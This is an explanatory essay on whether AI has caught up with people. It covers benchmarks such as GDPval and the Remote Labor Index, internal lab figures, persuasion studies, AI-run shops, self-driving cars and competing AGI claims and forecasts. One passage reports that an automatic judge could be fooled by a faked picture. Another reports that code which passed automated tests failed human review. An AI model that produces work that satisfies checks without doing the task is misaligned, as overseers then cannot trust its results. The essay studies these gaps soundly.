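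OpenAI reported GDPval scores of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and about 85% for GPT-5.5. These scores are raised by counting ties in the model's favour. A model that won 40% of comparisons, tied 20% and lost 40% would score 60% despite being no better than the professionals. GPT-5.5's score is too high for ties alone to explain, since the professionals won only about 15% of the comparisons. EconoTimes notes in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) that OpenAI gave no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra at launch. The evidence for OpenAI's claim therefore lacks the test that most resembles the company's definition of AGI.

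In other tests, an agent operates ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on one of these, OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Students completed about 72% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, but version 2.0 is a different test, so the similar scores don't mean that Astra has matched the students.

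OpenAI also promotes Astra's results on Agents' Last Exam, another test of computer use, and on AutomationBench, which covers office workflows across several applications. It calls Astra the leading model for computer use and professional work. Leading other models on these tests doesn't show how Astra compares with an office worker.

### Why tests of the same model disagree

GPT-5.5 scored about 85% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. People judged the results in both tests, so the kind of judge can't explain the gap. The index's freelance projects took over three times as long on average as GDPval's tasks, but length probably doesn't explain much of the gap either, because longer projects within the index were no harder for the models.

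The kind of work is a more likely explanation. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation, which a language model can produce largely by writing text and code. Many freelance projects end in a video or a 3D model, so the agent has to operate specialised programs and notice when something looks wrong. GDPval supplies the files and background for each task upfront. Freelance clients also supply a brief, but a single serious defect can make a large freelance project unusable.

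The choice of judge does affect results elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about the overall success rate of earlier models. It then put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the human judges' figure, and Opus 4.8's at 18.8%, more than twice their figure. The automatic judge couldn't reliably operate the software needed to inspect the work, so a faked picture could fool it. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, which makes it useful for comparing models with each other but not with people. OpenAI found a smaller problem with its automatic grader for GDPval, which agreed with experts about 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another about 71% of the time.

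Passing automatic tests can also be much easier than satisfying a human reviewer. In 2025 METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' tests in 38% of attempts, but none of the code that reviewers examined was ready to use unchanged, because it had faults such as missing documentation or poor formatting. The model is now old, but the comparison is unusually clean because the same work passed one standard and failed the other.

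Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities.

### Research inside AI companies

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's data on the tasks its own researchers give to AI agents, including the estimated share that the agents completed without human help.

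| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's formula to the October figures, taking the logarithmic midpoint of each band, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Both are far below what METR's own tasks would suggest for the latest models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success and finds that horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks that favour tidy tasks with mechanical scoring. That probably explains much of it, but the methods also differ. METR times newcomers, so a task it labels as five hours might take an OpenAI researcher one hour. METR also chooses tasks that somebody can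 do, while a researcher may ask an agent to try something impossible. Naam's benchmark figures are also estimates converted from Epoch's index rather than direct measurements.

OpenAI's figures are also an imperfect measure of progress. The company warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. If they give harder tasks to better agents, the success rate will understate how much the agents have improved.

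In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This doesn't contradict the table, because an agent may be able to do some tasks of that length and still fail most shorter ones. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

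In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, so this doesn't mean that Claude replaced 26% of the researchers. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The automatic judge for freelance projects gave too much credit to the newest models, and a similar bias here would make 26% too high, though nobody has shown that Anthropic's ratings have it.

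METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal information. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of this acceleration but found no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check METR's reasoning.

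Tests of individual models suggest what people still contribute. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR (2026) later judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

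A person working with a better model can still get much more done. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, using either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours. Everyone had AI help, so the experiment doesn't show how either model would compare with a person working alone.

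### Persuading people

AI is better than skilled people at persuasion, even though the task is open-ended and no program can check whether an argument is good. In "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI changed people's minds more than debate champions did. They also found that it was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

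This is stronger evidence than a survey of opinions because people donated their own money. The canvassers' result also concerns a paid job, though persuading people in conversation is only part of that job. A charity also has to decide whom to approach and keep its donors' trust for years.

Persuasiveness is hard to define but fairly easy to measure. Researchers can ask thousands of people for their views before and after a conversation, or count how much money they give. An AI can also draw on far more facts than a human debater can remember. This suggests that machines do not always lag in work that involves human judgement.

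### Running a shop

Profit is an obvious measure of a shop's success, but running a shop involves many small decisions whose effects may take months to appear. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude found suppliers and answered customers, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. It also passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. Later that year, Anthropic reported that newer models with better tools and stricter procedures had mostly stopped losing money.

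A larger trial went badly in 2026. Huxiu reports that an AI-run shop in San Francisco lost $62,000 in its first four months, fell behind on its rent and approved time off indiscriminately. No human manager ran an identical shop for comparison, and many new shops lose money at first. But an ordinary manager would probably have paid the rent on time and turned down some of the requests for time off.

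Backlund and Petersson (2025) included one human player in *Vending-Bench*, a simulation of running a vending machine. Players started with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, and the human finished with $844, but in its worst run the model ended with less money than it started with. A single inexperienced player is a weak baseline, and simulated customers don't haggle for discounts the way Anthropic's staff did.

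The real shops were harder to run because, unlike in the simulation, customers tried to take advantage of the manager and nobody had listed the rules beforehand. A good average also matters less if one bad month can close the shop.

### Driving and housework

None of these tests includes physical work such as plumbing, nursing or cooking. Among physical jobs, driving has the best comparison between machines and people. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the self-driving car company Waymo, compared the crash rates of its cars over their first 56.7 million miles without a human driver to those of people driving in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

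Serious crashes are rare, so the first figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 39% to 99%. The distance of about 57 million miles was also too short to compare deaths, because American drivers have only a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles. The cars drove only in areas that Waymo had chosen and mapped, and staff could advise them remotely. Within those limits, a narrow system already drives more safely than people. A human driver can still drive in an unfamiliar city or on a snowy mountain road with much less preparation.

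Household robots are further from matching people. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, organised by researchers at Stanford, AI systems controlled a simulated two-armed robot in 50 household tasks, such as tidying a room. The winning system scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. People had recorded 10,000 training demonstrations by remotely controlling the same kind of simulated robot. The robot's body could therefore do the work, and the AI system controlling it limited the score.

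That result is a year old, and robots may have improved a lot since then. But a simulated kitchen is easier than a real one, where objects can be wet, fragile or in the wrong place. A robot can't practise on real glasses through millions of failed attempts, because it would break too many. There is also no large dataset of how much force people use to pick things up, as there is of text.

### Whether automatic checking explains the pattern

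A common explanation of these results is that machines do better than people on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and worse on tasks that are open-ended, long or physical. Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, because a program can score millions of attempts at a proof or a piece of code. Business strategies can't be scored this way because their results take too long to arrive and depend on many things besides the strategy.

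| Work | Automatic check of the result? | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Proving open mathematical conjectures | Yes | AI, on some famous problems |
| Documents for 44 occupations | No | AI matched or beat the professional in most comparisons |
| Freelance projects | Not reliably | Professionals |
| Designing tests of AI | No | People |
| Persuasion | No, but researchers can measure its effect | AI |
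| Running a real shop | Profit, but only after months | AI did badly, with no matched human |
| Driving in selected cities | Crashes, over millions of miles | AI |
| Housework | Partly, in simulation | People, using the same simulated robot |

Mathematics, freelance work and test design fit the explanation, but professional documents and persuasion don't, because AI did well at them without an automatic check. Driving shows that physical work isn't always a weakness for AI.

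In OpenAI's internal figures for August to October, its agents had an estimated success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing code to run and serve its models. They did worse at the coding even though programs can test much of that code for correctness and speed, while deciding whether a training run looks unhealthy takes some judgement. Being able to check the result clearly wasn't enough for a high success rate, perhaps because the coding tasks were harder or longer.

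Models also differ from one another on work that computers can check. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Both subjects have automatic checks, so the difference must come from something else, such as what each company chose to train its models on.

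The length of a task by itself explains even less. Claude worked with a mathematician for months on the Riemann hypothesis, and longer freelance projects were no harder for AI than shorter ones. Length probably matters when early mistakes stay hidden and later work depends on them. Lean's proof checker exposes a mistake straight away, whereas a bad decision about a shop's staff or rent may not cause damage until weeks later.

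The explanation works better if "checkable" means that developers can score many attempts fairly accurately, cheaply and soon. The scores can come from people or programs. Expert ratings of documents, opinion surveys and miles of recorded driving all provide such scores to some extent, whereas running a shop gives one noisy result after several months. Success also depends on whether the AI has the background it needs and can perceive and control what it is working on, which would explain why it does better on a spreadsheet than on a 3D model of a bathroom.

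The tests may explain part of the pattern. Tasks with automatic checks are easy to turn into benchmarks, and developers then train AI on similar tasks. AI therefore gets the most practice on the kinds of work where people measure it most often. For many ordinary jobs, such as managing a team or repairing an old house, hardly anyone has run a matched comparison, so a high average on existing tests is weak evidence of how well AI would do most human work.

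## Expert judgement and forecasts on whether machines have caught up

When nobody has run a matched comparison for a kind of work, the main evidence is the judgement of people who know the systems well. A researcher who uses a model every day notices strengths and weaknesses that no benchmark covers. But experts often rely on the same few test results, so agreement among a hundred of them is much weaker evidence than a hundred separate observations. They also seldom learn quickly whether they were right. Unlike a weather forecaster, who knows by the next day, someone who predicts AGI for 2040 may have to wait 14 years.

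Some forecasts that people can already check were too optimistic, and others were too cautious. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of old forecasts, lists one that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI model solving a Millennium Prize problem during 2025. None did, but in November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. Cotra, who works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 in mid-January and by February considered the ones about software engineering much too conservative. Opinions about what today's models can do therefore deserve more weight than opinions about dates, since people can check them sooner.

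### The case that general intelligence has already arrived

In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that existing language models have general intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use a common definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They don't require perfection or expertise in every subject, because no individual can do everything, and they don't require the system to work like a brain.

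Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels, according to Erika Johnson's article for the university. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 experiment, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be. The second level includes gold-medal results at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues think models have reached the first two levels, and that this is enough to count as general intelligence.

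Chen and colleagues argue by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain what one has observed. People infer that a colleague understands a problem from conversation and from the problems the colleague solves, without looking inside the colleague's head. Chen and colleagues want to treat machines the same way, and they point out that people get credit for general intelligence on much weaker evidence than already exists for the models.

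Chen and colleagues also answer ten objections, one of which is that language models act only when someone gives them a task. They reply that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and compare such a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered questions accurately but only when asked. That seems right about intelligence in general, but the reply fits badly with their own definition, because deciding what needs doing is itself a cognitive task and most jobs involve a good deal of it.

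Their answer to the objection that models have no body has a similar problem. They mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and an imaginary alien who talks to people by radio, both of whom are obviously intelligent. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story replies that the alien still couldn't do every cognitive task humans do, because some of those tasks involve controlling a body. Many definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks, which is reasonable, but it is a choice about what to count.

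A third objection is that children learn from far fewer examples than models need. Chen and colleagues answer that someone who takes ten years to master chess is as good a player as someone who takes one, but anyone who defines intelligence as efficiency in learning, as Chollet does, would call the faster learner more intelligent. A blogger also complains in *Turing cycles* (2026) that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people use for something more specific.

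### Whether good answers are enough

Nature later published a reply, *AI and the human mind*, in which Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the brain produces thought, so when a person solves a problem, intelligence has no rival explanation. Engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, and that establishing AGI would require finding behaviour the mechanism can't fully explain.

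This standard is too strict. Everything a machine does follows from its mechanism, so no machine could meet it, and people would fail it too if neuroscientists finished explaining the brain. The operating principle also explains less than Vannacci suggests. Knowing that natural selection favours survival doesn't tell anyone how a person does calculus. Bergen, one of the four academics, told Johnson that researchers "do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

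The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better objection on Daily Nous. He imagines an enormous table that lists a sensible reply to every possible typed conversation. It would pass any written test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Behaviour is therefore only evidence of intelligence, and how strong that evidence is depends on what else one knows. A quick look is enough to identify an apple in an ordinary shop, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been working hard to make convincing fakes. Maudlin thinks people should be similarly cautious about language models, given what they know about how engineers build them.

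Today's models don't work like Maudlin's table, because they have proved theorems whose proofs nobody had written down. But his point about background knowledge still matters. Someone who passes a law exam can almost certainly remember yesterday's meeting and notice that a chair is broken, because these abilities usually go together in people. A model might pass the exam but do neither of the other two things. So it is reasonable to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person, and to test its abilities one by one.

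Such tests support part of Chen and colleagues' conclusion, that today's models are competent across a very wide range of subjects. It is much less clear whether the models can do "almost all" cognitive tasks, since they still often fail at freelance projects and running a shop.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

Seven months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar claim at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. He told reporters that people could decide for themselves whether the model was AGI, but added, "I think we're there." *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) takes the quotation from the Washington Post. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports a more tentative version, that AGI's arrival "might be about this model".

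Brockman was vaguer still in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026), which was recorded before the launch. According to a Chinese summary, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”* (卜), he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" that no longer triggered anything in a contract. Huxiu reports that a fixed term has replaced the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, so no expert panel had to verify Brockman's statement. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

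Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". But in an earlier podcast, summarised in 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he said that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was already near the threshold.

A few days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" and that getting from ChatGPT to Astra had taken only four years. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, reads this as implying that huge amounts of computing power produce leaps in intelligence, a message that suits a company selling the chips. Astra can't have been what first convinced Huang, because he had made the same claim before it came out. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists a news report of that earlier claim on 30 August.

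A commercial interest doesn't make a claim false, and critics have reputations to protect too. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on the day of the launch, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2026), a prominent sceptic of language models, calls the model impressive. He takes its shorthand notes on the puzzle games as support for his long-held view that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He doubts that success on those games proves AGI, and expects many failures on open-ended tasks. He says the key unknown is how robust the new ability is, and labels his whole assessment very tentative.

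Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra didn't fail at something trivial for an eight-year-old. He may well be right, but such a failure would show only that Astra doesn't match every human ability. A system that fails at a few tasks that are easy for a child could still do most office work better than most adults.

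### Ten tasks chosen in advance

It is harder for people to change the standard later if they agree on the test beforehand. On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, and the two agree that success at eight would be strong evidence that AI is general.

| Difficulty | Tasks |
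|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot; do the same for a new novel; write accurate and engaging short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most able people | Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a Nobel-level discovery; convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

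Brundage wins if AI can do eight by the end of 2027. He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, odds that normally make sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. But both men promised to give their stakes to charity whatever happens. The result mainly affects which charity gets the money, so the odds are weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than they look.

The rules allow some tailoring to each task, using up to about $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but not ten completely separate systems. The bet excludes physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. A panel of judges will decide the outcome.

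In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Several now look within reach. AI has written computer-checked proofs of some of the hardest theorems in mathematics, but the bet requires it to convert other people's proofs and to succeed on all 20 papers in a sample from different fields. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture could plausibly count as a Nobel-level discovery if the judges treat mathematics as science. Astra learns small puzzle games faster than most people, but the bet's "almost any new video game" includes much longer and more complicated ones.

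Hardly anyone could do eight of these tasks, and most people would fail all six of the harder ones. Passing would therefore be strong evidence of general ability, but a system that failed could still be as general as an ordinary person.

Researchers proposed many other tests long before Astra. They include Turing's imitation game; the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's home; and the Employment Test, which is about doing jobs people are paid to do. A week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society, which promotes research on AGI, compared the model with some of these tests. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have never agreed on one.

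The Society had evidence on the imitation game only from earlier GPT models. It found that nobody had directly tested Astra on several other proposed parts of general intelligence. Astra's published scores were also very uneven, with 97.6% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems and 41.4% on AutomationBench, the test of office workflows.

The Society also cautions against crediting one model with another's work. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations appeared within days of the launch, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. Crediting every AI success to one imaginary system would make that system look far more general than any real one.

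### Forecasts

Other experts think machines have yet to catch up and try to forecast when they will. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports on an April and May poll of AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) compares August surveys of the company's staff and the US public.

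In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The AI researcher Ege Erdil also gave estimates that month, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

| Who | Milestone | Answer |
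|---|---|---|
| Panel of experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Panel of superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 |
| Anthropic staff who responded | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% expect it |
| US adults | The same | 39% expect it |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
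| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About a 20% chance |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

An intelligence explosion is a rapid series of improvements in which AI builds better AI. In a related estimate, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automating AI research and development by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%, up from about 15%, and admits that such guesses are unstable. This is close to the 20% that Erdil, whom many people would call a sceptic, gives for roughly the same period. Someone can expect full automation to take until 2040 and still think there is a serious chance of dramatic change within three years.

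The panel's medians are easy to misread because they are conditional on AI reaching the milestone this century. If a forecaster gives that an 80% chance, their conditional median is the year by which they see a 40% chance, which is half of 80%. The year by which they see a 50% chance would be later.

The word "every" also makes the forecast date later. If there were 500 such occupations and AI led in 495, it would still not have reached the milestone. A median of 2050 is therefore compatible with machines overtaking professionals in most office jobs much sooner.

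### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement is about words, because people who agree about what models can do can still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Chen and colleagues compare models with an ordinary person, while Anthropic's term "powerful AI" refers to something far stronger. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes a description of a system that exceeds the most capable humans, works alone for weeks and runs as millions of copies.

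Different definitions don't explain the gap between Patel's forecast and the panel's. Matching the best experts in every field is probably harder than beating the 90th percentile in every office occupation, yet Patel expects it about 20 years earlier. Part of the gap may come from timing, because the panel answered before any model had mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games and before OpenAI's October proofs. Patel cites the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason for changing position. A new poll of the same panel would show how much those results matter to people who hadn't already taken a public position.

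Survey results also depend on who answers. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and perhaps more likely to fill in a survey about it. Their employer also benefits if customers and investors share their optimism. But they may see unreleased models and internal results that outsiders can't. The staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do, so the gap between 91% and 39% mostly reflects how fast each group expects progress to continue. Superforecasters are less likely to have a commercial stake, but they earned their reputations mostly on questions about the next few months or years, and nobody knows whether that skill carries over to forecasts about 2047.

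The hardest disagreement to resolve is whether success in mathematics will spread to everything else. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that such automation would lead to superintelligence.

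Patel's inference is strongest for the parts of AI research that resemble mathematics, such as making a training program run faster, where a computer can measure each attempt. It is weaker for choosing which questions to study, and METR found that Claude Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. It is weaker still for fields such as medicine or management, where the effects of a bad decision may not show for months. AI's success at persuasion shows that progress doesn't stop at tasks a program can check, so the gap may narrow, but nobody can reliably predict how fast.

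Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect people and organisations, more than AI's capabilities, to set the pace of its effects on society. They therefore recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. If they are right about the pace, employment figures are a poor test of whether machines have caught up. One forecaster gave a 25% chance that by 2027 AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge jobs. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten proposed a bet on whether employment in those jobs would fall by 5% by the end of that year. But the forecaster could be right about the AI and still lose the bet, because employers might take years to trust it, reorganise around it and stop hiring people.
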